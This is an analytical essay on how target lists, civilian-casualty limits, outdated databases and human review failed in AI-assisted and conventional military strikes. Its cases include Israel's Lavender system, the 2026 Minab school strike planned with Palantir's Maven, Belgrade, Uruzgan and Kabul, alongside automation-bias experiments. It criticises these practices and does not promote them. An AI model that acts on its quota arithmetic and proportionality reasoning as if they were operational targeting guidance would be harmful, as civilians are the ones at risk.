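Aviv Kochavi, who had recently retired as the Israeli military's chief of staff, gave the best-known figures on the growth of its target lists. In Ynetnews' *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the fighting of May 2021, he said, the new targeting directorate produced 100 a day with the help of AI, and the army attacked half of them.

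Kochavi was describing the directorate's targets in general, not Lavender's names. At 100 targets a day, with half of them attacked, eleven days of fighting would yield 1,100 targets and 550 attacks, which is fairly close to the 450 targets the army hit with the help of data science, according to The Washington Post. But in late 2022 Kochavi had made a smaller claim, that military intelligence now identified as many targets in a month as it once had in a year, according to JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month’*. That is a twelvefold increase, while going from 50 targets a year to 100 a day is a 730-fold increase, though for the larger figure Kochavi may have been comparing a quiet year with the busiest days of a war.

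Producing targets faster doesn't prove that the army lowered its standards. Software that detects disturbed soil in satellite images may find more real rocket launchers than analysts could, at the same standard of proof. That standard comes under pressure when commanders want targets faster than good candidates turn up. Kingsley reports that in October 2023 the air force got through much of its list of vetted targets within days. Five officers said that many intelligence officers were then encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, and B. remembered people shouting at his unit to bring them more.

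When analysts work down a ranked list, a daily quota sets the threshold, which can fall without anyone ordering them to accept weaker evidence. Suppose the force in the example takes the 500 highest-scoring men left on the list each day and learns nothing new in the meantime. Fighters make up 96 percent of the men taken in the first month, 72 percent over the next 16 days, and 37 percent over the 25 days after that.

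A shortage of munitions, by contrast, limited who was struck. B. regretted wasting bombs on policemen partly because bombs were scarce, and another officer recalled that the army would not use an expensive precision bomb on a junior militant. If he lived in a high-rise, which an unguided bomb could not strike without destroying much more, the army left him alone. Some people may therefore have survived because precision bombs were expensive, regardless of the evidence against them.

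Quotas can have this effect even when targets aren't scored. During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, General Wesley Clark, the alliance's supreme commander, demanded 2,000 targets, according to *Kill Chain*, an essay on the history of targeting. The essay relies on a book by Jon Lindsay, who served in that war as a Navy intelligence officer. With so many targets to find, the staff could easily justify any target by some connection to Slobodan Milošević's Serbian government, and in effect they lowered the threshold by accepting weaker arguments.

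If the threshold stays fixed, demand for more strikes can also lead commanders to bomb the same targets again. NATO's political leaders approved targets slowly and refused many of those Clark wanted. By the start of the second week they had approved only about 100, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study from the research organization RAND. As many as 80 percent of the strikes in the first month were on fixed targets that NATO had already hit. Some of these were useful because the Serbs made repairs quickly, but the study attributes the repeat strikes mainly to the shortage of approved targets, the slow approvals and Clark's desire to keep bombing. Pilots called it "bouncing rubble." They were risking their lives for very little, although bombing the same building again was unlikely to add a new targeting mistake.

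### The number of civilians allowed per target

The threshold decides whom a force may attack. A second adjustable number decides how many civilians it may expect to kill along with him. According to Kingsley, Israeli protocols have four levels, which allow an officer to endanger no civilians, up to five, up to ten or up to 20. The investigation, which drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reports these changes:

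| Date | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| October 7, 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| October 8 | Up to 500 a day for all strikes together; lifted two days later |
| November 5 | Special permission needed above 10 for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat |
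| Late January 2024 | Special permission needed for nearly all strikes that deadly, except on the most senior commanders |

Abraham's sources gave similar limits for the first weeks, either 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. added that the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again, which doesn't match the orders Kingsley describes. Perhaps B.'s command had its own rule. The limits were much higher for senior commanders. One source said the army authorized the killing of about 300 civilians in a strike on Ayman Nofal, who led Hamas's brigade in central Gaza.

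American limits in the war against the Islamic State were far stricter, at least on paper. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that war, said the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and that even for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

The IDF says its procedures require a separate assessment of every strike and don't allow strikes by category. It has acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement changed after October 7. A fixed limit is compatible with separate assessments if it only sets a ceiling or determines which officer must approve the strike. But Abraham's sources say that for junior militants the limit replaced the assessment. In *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), legal experts say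 armed forces must judge proportionality strike by strike.

The number of bystanders killed per strike can affect total civilian deaths much more than the accuracy of the target list. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes from a list that is 90 percent right, and each strike kills five bystanders. It kills 100 men it wrongly took for fighters and 5,000 bystanders. Raising the list's precision to 96 percent would spare 60 of the men, while reducing the average to four bystanders per strike would spare 1,000 people. A tight limit on bystander deaths also reduces the number of strikes. When the limit dropped to five, B. found that attacks became "really difficult" because his unit could not bomb a house if the whole family was home.

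The two numbers also imply very different ratios of *b* to *c*. Accepting 15 civilian deaths to kill one junior fighter makes sense only if killing him is worth at least as much as those 15 lives, so *b* must be at least 15 times *c*. A 90 percent threshold implies that *c* is nine times *b*. The two ratios therefore differ by a factor of at least 135. If *b* were 15 times *c*, the formula would give a threshold of one in 16, or about 6 percent. That is roughly the chance, before checking his score, that any man in the invented territory is a fighter.

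The law applies different rules to the two kinds of death. It prohibits attacks directed at civilians but tolerates incidental deaths that are not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A commander can therefore defend both numbers by citing different rules, but not by a single judgment about what lives are worth. The advantage also depends on the target being a fighter. If there is only a 63 percent chance that he is, the expected advantage is 63 percent of what it would be if he were certainly one, and the number of acceptable incidental deaths should fall with it. The reported limits varied with a target's rank, but none of the officers describes a limit that varied with the target's rating.

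Officers can also mistake a limit for a goal. Military officials described the cap of 500 a day as a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told The New York Times that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota they had to reach.

Finally, a limit applies to the deaths an officer expects, and that estimate may be badly wrong. Israeli officers often assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as the surrounding area, which they judged from phone use. On November 16, 2023, the military bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City in what it said was an attempt to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, and the neighborhood had since largely emptied, so by Kingsley's account the formula would have produced an estimate of a handful of people. But relatives had moved in, and 52 people were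 in the house. Two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. With an estimate that low, even a limit of five might have allowed the strike.

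## How did a school stay on a list of military targets?

The Israeli estimate for the Malaka house failed because the people inside had changed. A building's use can change too, and a database may list a building as a barracks for years after the soldiers have left.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary American investigation found that officers at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

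### The strike and the dead

The strike came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and when the news reached Minab, the teachers called parents to collect their children, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The missiles came about an hour later and hit at least five buildings in the compound. Video from that day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the base next door, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*.

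Accounts of the attack on the school conflict. Just Security describes three strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. But a father who was waiting at the door said two more blasts followed within five or ten seconds, which would have left no time to move anyone. He spoke to The Washington Post in the presence of a media organization with government ties, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). If minutes passed between the missiles, someone might have been able to stop the later ones.

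Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. Airwars, a London-based group that tracks conflicts, has identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children no older than 13, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have also given a total of 168, but Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, cites them as counting 168 children and 14 adults, perhaps because somebody mistook the total for the number of children. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers were killed, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. A letter from members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) cites a reported 175 dead, including 120 children, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, also including 120 children. The Airwars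 count is the best supported because it identifies victims by name, though its researchers had to work from outside Iran.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that "we never target civilians." President Trump first suggested that Iran had fired the missile and said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that outdated intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but doubted that anyone would ever establish what happened. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, testified in May that the investigation was complex because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. A base next to the school could be a lawful target, but the school itself was not. If planners had known about the school, they would have had to weigh the danger to the children before attacking the base, and they could have attacked when the classrooms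 were empty.

### A category that ages

Analysts had once classified the building at Minab as military, and that stored classification served as the proxy for its use on the day of the attack. The law requires an object to be a military objective "in the circumstances ruling at the time," so an entry that was correct in 2012 doesn't establish that the building was a military objective in 2026.

The database entry was apparently correct when analysts made it, but by the time of the attack it had been wrong for about ten years. Satellite images show a wall between the school and the base by 2015, separate entrances for the school by early 2016, and a play area by 2017. Just Security adds that the watchtowers disappeared, and that the asphalt gained the markings of a sports field and the walls a blue and pink color scheme. The school also had a website.

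A simple model shows how such errors build up. If a share *r* of the buildings on a list leaves military use each year, and nobody updates the list, the share of labels still correct after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table assumes that *r* is 1 percent and that every label was correct at the start.

| Years since the last check | Labels still right | Wrong labels per 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
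| 1 | 99% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 49 |
| 10 | 90% | 96 |
| 20 | 82% | 182 |

If analysts checked every building every two years and corrected any errors, no more than 2 percent of the labels would ever be wrong, however old the list. The rate of 1 percent a year is invented, and the true rate must vary a great deal between buildings. An office block on the edge of a base is much more likely to change use than a missile silo, so a force short of analysts should check the office blocks first. The longer intervals in the table are realistic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes an investigation by the Los Angeles Times, says American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

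Officials reviewed the Minab site several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the database. The images they used were reportedly seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so the age of the images alone doesn't explain the mistake. To catch it, a reviewer would have had to look at the images and check whether the site's label was still correct.

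Accounts differ on how the building was labeled. The Decoder says the United States had classified it as a naval facility. One person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that it was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another said the target list included an arms depot in the same area, but did not know whether officers had confused the two buildings or had missed the depot.

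### The note and the warnings

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. An American official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but the people developing targets did not know this. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list for years after this warning.

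The school stayed on the list partly because of how the military keeps its records. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Each site in the database has an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that for Minab this was probably either the DIA or Centcom's intelligence staff, and that the volume of targets could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts working at Centcom.

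The Pentagon also keeps a no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, which should have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office until its 2025 cuts, said it was well known there that the list was out of date.

Commanders could tell that their information was old even without the analyst's note. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders reportedly bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. An alert is weaker evidence than the analyst's note, because it shows only that an entry is old, not that it is wrong. If thousands of entries carried alerts, officers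 may have become used to dismissing them, but nobody has published the number.

Another possible check was target vetting, an optional step in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but it isn't publicly known whether the review included vetting.

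Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time and means available. The target at Minab could not move, the United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades, and commercial satellites could photograph the site. Just Security finds the failure to check hard to reconcile with that duty, and treats it as a separate violation from hitting the school. It doubts that the strike was a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which requires intent, and considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more likely charge. Holding senior commanders criminally responsible would probably require evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the wrong label, since general alerts about old data may not be enough.

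### Belgrade and circular reporting

During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the Federal Directorate of Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav government agency and the only target the CIA nominated in the war.

Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* retells the story from the book by Jon Lindsay, the former Navy intelligence officer. The CIA's analysts had a street address for the directorate but no coordinates, so they estimated its location from three outdated maps. They were off by 440 meters and picked the building that the embassy had recently moved into. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities had not been updated. Several reviews then approved the target because each relied on the one before.

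Lindsay calls this circular reporting. As documents supporting a claim accumulate, they seem to confirm it independently, although they all rely on the same source. In Belgrade, Lindsay writes, this accumulation "created the illusion of multiple validations."

The difference between real and apparent confirmation can be large. Suppose three reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of noticing that a target is wrong. If they use independent evidence, all three miss the error less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If the second and third only read the first reviewer's report, the error gets through 20 percent of the time. If all three check the coordinates against the same faulty map, it gets through every time. The file shows three approvals in each case, so an officer who sees only the file can't tell the cases apart.

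At Belgrade the analysts put a real target in the wrong place, while at Minab they apparently had the right place but an outdated category for it. In both cases another part of the government had the correct information, and somebody had doubts that didn't stop the strike. On the night of the Belgrade strike, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters with misgivings. When asked specifically about collateral damage, the analyst couldn't name a concern, and the attack went ahead.

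### What the Maven Smart System does

American officers planned the Iran campaign with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to analyze drone video, and which Google left in 2018 after its employees protested. In the first 24 hours of the war, the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

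Maven first combines data from different sources. In 2024, Centcom's version put 179 of them on one map, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Officers had previously moved information by hand between eight or nine systems. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in live video with a yellow box, which a person can accept or reject. The system also uses stored records, including the DIA's databases, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026).

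According to Baker, a marked object becomes a formal candidate for attack after three clicks. The candidate then moves across columns on the screen, each a stage of review, like a task on a project-management board. Maven also ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time, distance and fuel. An officer chooses from these options and can then order the strike, watch its effects and assess the damage in the same program.

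In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven performed as well as the more than 2,000 staff in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Language models were a late addition to the system. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to classified networks. Users can ask such a model questions in plain English and have it summarize documents or look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, said language models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold speedup from computer vision. The Pentagon later ordered its contractors to remove Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

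Sources disagree about whether Claude proposed targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that it suggested about 1,000 on the first day. Defense One says that it made no direct recommendations and served mainly as an interface to other parts of Maven. Baker also says that language models don't detect targets. The disagreement may be partly about words. If an officer asks for every naval facility near a port and the model retrieves them from a database, it has produced a list of targets without detecting any. A building wrongly recorded as a naval facility would be on that list whichever model the officer used.

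### Whether AI was to blame

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials told The New York Times in March 2026 that the cause was probably "human error in wartime" and not new technology. Former military officials and others gave more detail in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said that analysts build target lists over many years and that reviewers normally recheck the targets a day or two before a strike. These reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the site's military label unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since software can compare images and search the Iranian business listings in which the school appeared.

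This explains how the label came to be wrong, and it is consistent with a former senior defense official's comment to The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. It explains less convincingly why nobody caught the error, because CNN later reported alerts in the targeting platform, which suggests that officers had a reason to look again.

Baker blames the way Maven changed the organization around it. People used to carry information between separate systems, which gave them chances to disagree, ask questions and notice that a category no longer fit. Maven put everything on one screen and let a few people do the work of many. Baker writes that the school was visible on Google Maps but nobody looked it up, and that nobody was going to when they were making a thousand decisions an hour.

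The thousand decisions an hour were a goal from the Army's exercises, and would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. The first day in Iran was much slower. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, so a team of 20 could have given each target nearly half an hour of one person's time, even if the team had started that morning. The IDF says the two militaries had in fact spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, so there was probably time for an internet search.

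The analyst's note also weakens Baker's point about consolidation. The note failed to reach commanders because two systems were separate, and joining them might have saved the school. A mistake of this kind can also happen without Maven, as it did when several reviews failed to stop the strike on the embassy in Belgrade. Baker's point about what commanders valued is stronger. If they bypassed the alerts for expediency, they treated checking as a delay, and a system built and praised for its speed would have encouraged that. An article in Lawfare likewise blames the Pentagon's practices rather than the presence of AI.

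Later reports put more of the blame on AI. O'Connor writes that by November, media accounts citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and "an over-reliance on AI."

Overreliance here could mean that officers accepted a target because Maven had ranked it highly, or that they assumed the software had checked the DIA's label when it had only copied it. Just Security raises the second possibility, writing that AI may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence." Either would also be a human error, so the early and later accounts may both be right. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error."

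The final report of the Pentagon's investigation might show which of these happened. An officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April 2026, and Centcom has held it since. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. Other sources told CNN that commanders had not ordered the in-depth review that the DIA usually does after a notable strike, but the official said the investigation was meant to replace it. In October, Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing and that the results would come out in due time, RIA Novosti reported. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released them.

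## Why do human reviewers approve wrong targets?

Officials may have missed the school at Minab because they never looked closely. But Americans watched their targets for hours before two mistaken strikes in Afghanistan. No software scored these targets. People judged them from signs they saw on video, and others had the chance to correct those judgments.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod in Uruzgan province. Intercepted communications described insurgents massing to attack them. A few miles away, vehicles were driving in the dark with their headlights on, and the Afghan troops said nobody did that there except to bring reinforcements. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for three and a half hours. The ground commander could not see the vehicles and relied on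 what the crew told his air controller.

The three vehicles held more than 30 civilians. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reconstructs the morning from the Army's investigation file, which includes the crew's conversations. The table lists some of the signs they discussed.

| What the crew saw | What they took it for | What it was, or may have been |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers stopping at dawn to pray | A habit of the Taliban | The ordinary dawn prayer |
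| A child helping to load a car | An accomplice, probably a teenager | A child |
| A scuffle at the back of the pickup | Fighters seizing a human shield | Perhaps someone helping a child aboard |
| Passengers getting out without rifles | Fighters who had left their rifles inside | Perhaps people who had no rifles |
| The vehicles turning west | An attempt to outflank the Americans | Travelers driving away from the village |

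The crew thought they saw one man with a rifle, and analysts in Florida watching the same video also reported a possible weapon. From then on the crew called the passengers "MAMs," for military-age males. When the analysts reported children, the pilot complained that they were quick to see children but slow to see rifles, and the camera operator said that "teenagers can fight."

The analysts also doubted that the vehicles were attacking. One wrote to the crew that the vehicles were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking." The crew never passed this on to the ground force. The pilot later told investigators that assuming an attack was the "most conservative call" because it protected the troops on the ground. In effect, he used a low threshold for assuming an attack, since he thought missing one would be worse than misjudging a convoy.

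The reports also became more alarming as they passed between headquarters. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the helicopter crews heard that troops were already in a fight. One helicopter officer radioed that 35 to 50 Taliban were approaching in trucks with heavy weapons. The ground commander wanted to let the vehicles come closer before deciding. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded special operations forces in Afghanistan, walked into his operations center and asked, "Have we dropped?" His deputy defended the wait, but Benton telephoned the headquarters in Kandahar, and the officer who answered understood that Benton wanted a strike. Benton told investigators he had wanted to hit the vehicles in open country, away from any village.

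The helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the vehicles and stopped when their crews noticed brightly colored clothing, a sign that women and children were present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). The attack killed up to 23 people and wounded 12. The exact toll is unclear, but the US Army paid compensation for 23 deaths, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

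Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information suggesting that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed command posts for failing to analyze the situation and give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles posed no threat, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

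The travelers in the convoy had little chance to show that they were not a threat. When investigators asked the air controller whether the travelers could have done anything to prevent the attack, he said they could have "travelled north."

### An aid worker's errands in Kabul

On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the city's airport, and commanders expected another attack. The missile killed seven children and three men, including the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American humanitarian organization, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

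The Americans had watched Ahmadi's car for about eight hours without knowing who he was. Military officials suspected him of visiting an Islamic State safe house and loading explosives into the car. The New York Times reconstructed his day from security-camera footage and interviews with colleagues and relatives, and found that he had been driving colleagues to and from work and that the supposed explosives were probably containers of water for his family.

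The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, found that the car, the driver and the cargo had posed no risk to American forces. Said's *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021) attributes the deaths to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. It found no violation of law and called the use of the rules of engagement understandable, given the available information and the perceived threat. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reports that the strike team missed evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch.

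Said's main criticism was that nobody had argued for an innocent explanation of the evidence. In Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021), he said someone doing so might have told the strike team that they were using each new piece of information to reaffirm that this was the right vehicle, when the activity "could also be very benign."

Commanders disagreed about whether haste was to blame. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, had said the strike "was not a rushed strike," but Said thought the eight-hour timeline made careful analysis difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. Both may be right, since analysts can watch a car for eight hours and still not have time to find out who owns it, where he works and whose houses he is visiting.

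### How ambiguous signs add up

Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. In both strikes, the observers began with a reason for suspicion and then saw behavior that was consistent with either an attack or an ordinary day.

Reviewers can become nearly certain that a target is hostile by misreading each of many signs slightly. Suppose a crew starts out thinking there is a 5 percent chance that a convoy is hostile. It then sees ten things that families do as often as fighters, such as stopping to pray or to repair a tire. None of these should change the odds. But if the crew treats each one as twice as likely to come from fighters, the ten multiply the odds by 1,024, and the crew's estimate rises from 5 percent to 98 percent.

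Watching for longer makes this error worse, because there are more signs to misread. It also makes the strike harder to question, since the crew can point to hours of observation. The Uruzgan crew treated seeing a rifle as evidence of an attack, but when they saw no weapons, they took that as a sign that the male passengers were hiding them.

### Reviews that repeat the criterion

A second person can catch such errors only by testing the claim with other evidence. Before the Uruzgan strike, the analysts in Florida could have done this, since their job was to interpret the video for the crew. But at one point the pilot decided to report a weapon to the air controller before looking at the analysts' messages, expecting the analysts to agree. He would then have been using their interpretation to confirm his own rather than to test it.

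Jon Lindsay, who described the circular reporting behind the Belgrade bombing, found a similar problem when he studied special operations targeting in Iraq. According to *Kill Chain*, the staff became less willing to question a target as its file grew thicker. They had more ways to build a case than to inspect it, and they took part in the hunt by producing targets.

The most extreme reported example is the human check on the names Lavender produced. B., the senior Israeli officer who spoke to Abraham, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He mainly confirmed that the person was male, because Hamas's military wing has no women and a woman's name indicated a mistake. He said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

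Checking only that a target is male catches very few of the errors that matter. Suppose a list contains 900 fighters, 90 civilian men and 10 civilian women. At 20 seconds a name, one officer can check all 1,000 people in about five and a half hours. This removes the ten women and raises the share of fighters on the list from 90 percent to 90.9 percent. All 90 civilian men stay on the list, and each man's file now records a human approval.

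The IDF denies that its officers reviewed targets this way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) also calls the reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect." Citing The Washington Post, it attributes the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. But B. was describing his own work, and other officers told The New York Times that standards differed between units, so his account could be accurate even if it doesn't describe the whole army.

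If commanders asked only for a check of the target's sex, the officers were carrying out a policy rather than placing too much trust in a machine. B. understood that he was adding nothing, so training him to be more skeptical of software would not have changed the result unless he also had the authority to reject names.

### Seconds per decision

The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour with Maven would leave little time for better review. If 20 soldiers divide the work and never pause, they have 72 seconds per decision. If two soldiers must examine each target separately, each has 36 seconds. If one commander must then approve all the targets, he or she has 3.6 seconds for each.

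Reviewing 1,000 targets an hour would take 167 people if each target got ten minutes of one person's attention, and 500 if each got half an hour. At that pace, saving staff conflicts with checking targets carefully. A decision in an exercise may be a smaller task than reviewing a whole file, such as matching a weapon to a target that others have already vetted. In that case, 72 seconds could be enough, but only if the earlier vetting was sound.

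Reviewers under time pressure are more likely to approve a proposed target, because approving it is quicker and easier than finding evidence against it. Giving them more time allows them to look for that evidence but doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Experiments with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. People may act on a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because it gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. In 1988, for example, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

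Their experiment measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. In most trials, an adviser then suggested an answer, which could be right or wrong, and participants could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

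On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

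The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 45.1 percent for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets. These figures don't clearly show strong aversion to AI advice. The design would give the cadets about 520 easy trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer wasn't rejecting the advice.

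Cadets changed their answers in 6.1 percent of trials with a human adviser and 6.5 percent with an AI. They changed them nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent, compared with 4.6 percent). Deferring more to such an adviser is sensible if the description is true, but the result suggests that announcing a figure such as Lavender's reported 90 percent accuracy would make reviewers less likely to object to a particular name. An earlier research review that the paper cites found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

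The earlier *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants were told that mistakes in a simulated drone war could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. After receiving a robot's assessment, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile.

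The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, and its opinions were in fact random. In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in these cases fell to 53.8 percent, from 72.1 percent for first answers overall. In the second experiment, 423 online participants reversed 67.3 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. Making the robot less humanlike made little difference. People still reversed in 65.1 percent of cases when it was a simple machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

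The difference between the studies probably has a lot to do with what participants could check. The cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. In the first experiment, participants who gave in to the robot had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Neither study shows that people trust machines more than other people, because Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser and the cadets treated human and machine advisers much alike.

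### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

A targeting cell differs from both experiments in ways that could make deference weaker or stronger. Its members can ask for more surveillance, consult a lawyer or postpone the decision, but they may also be tired, have a quota to meet or be under pressure from a senior officer. The experiments' participants worked alone, and nobody died if they were wrong. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for detecting threats and was meant only to make the decision feel serious. West Point cadets are more like the members of a targeting cell, but they are students, and identifying an airplane by its wings is much easier than deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group.

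We therefore can't use the results to estimate how often officers wrongly approve targets. But they give us reason to expect reviewers to defer more when they are unsure and have no evidence of their own, as when an officer sees only a name and a score.

People's own accounts may understate how much they defer to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral decisions, several participants said they distrusted a computer's morals, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. But people may not notice when advice has influenced them, and they have more reason to resist a machine's advice on a moral dilemma than on a blurred image.

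Newer software could leave reviewers with even less to check. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents built on language models will decide which sensors to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when they have enough evidence. For example, an agent might combine a video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy and an intercepted request for fuel. The reviewer would receive a coherent account that they had no part in making. Davidovic concludes that human judgment would then be ineffectual at that stage, and that some of these systems can't justifiably be used in lethal operations. This argument is about likely uses rather than observed ones. A human crew gave the ground commander in Uruzgan the same kind of ready-made account, but an agent could do so for many more targets at once.

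### Slower shifts in Iraq

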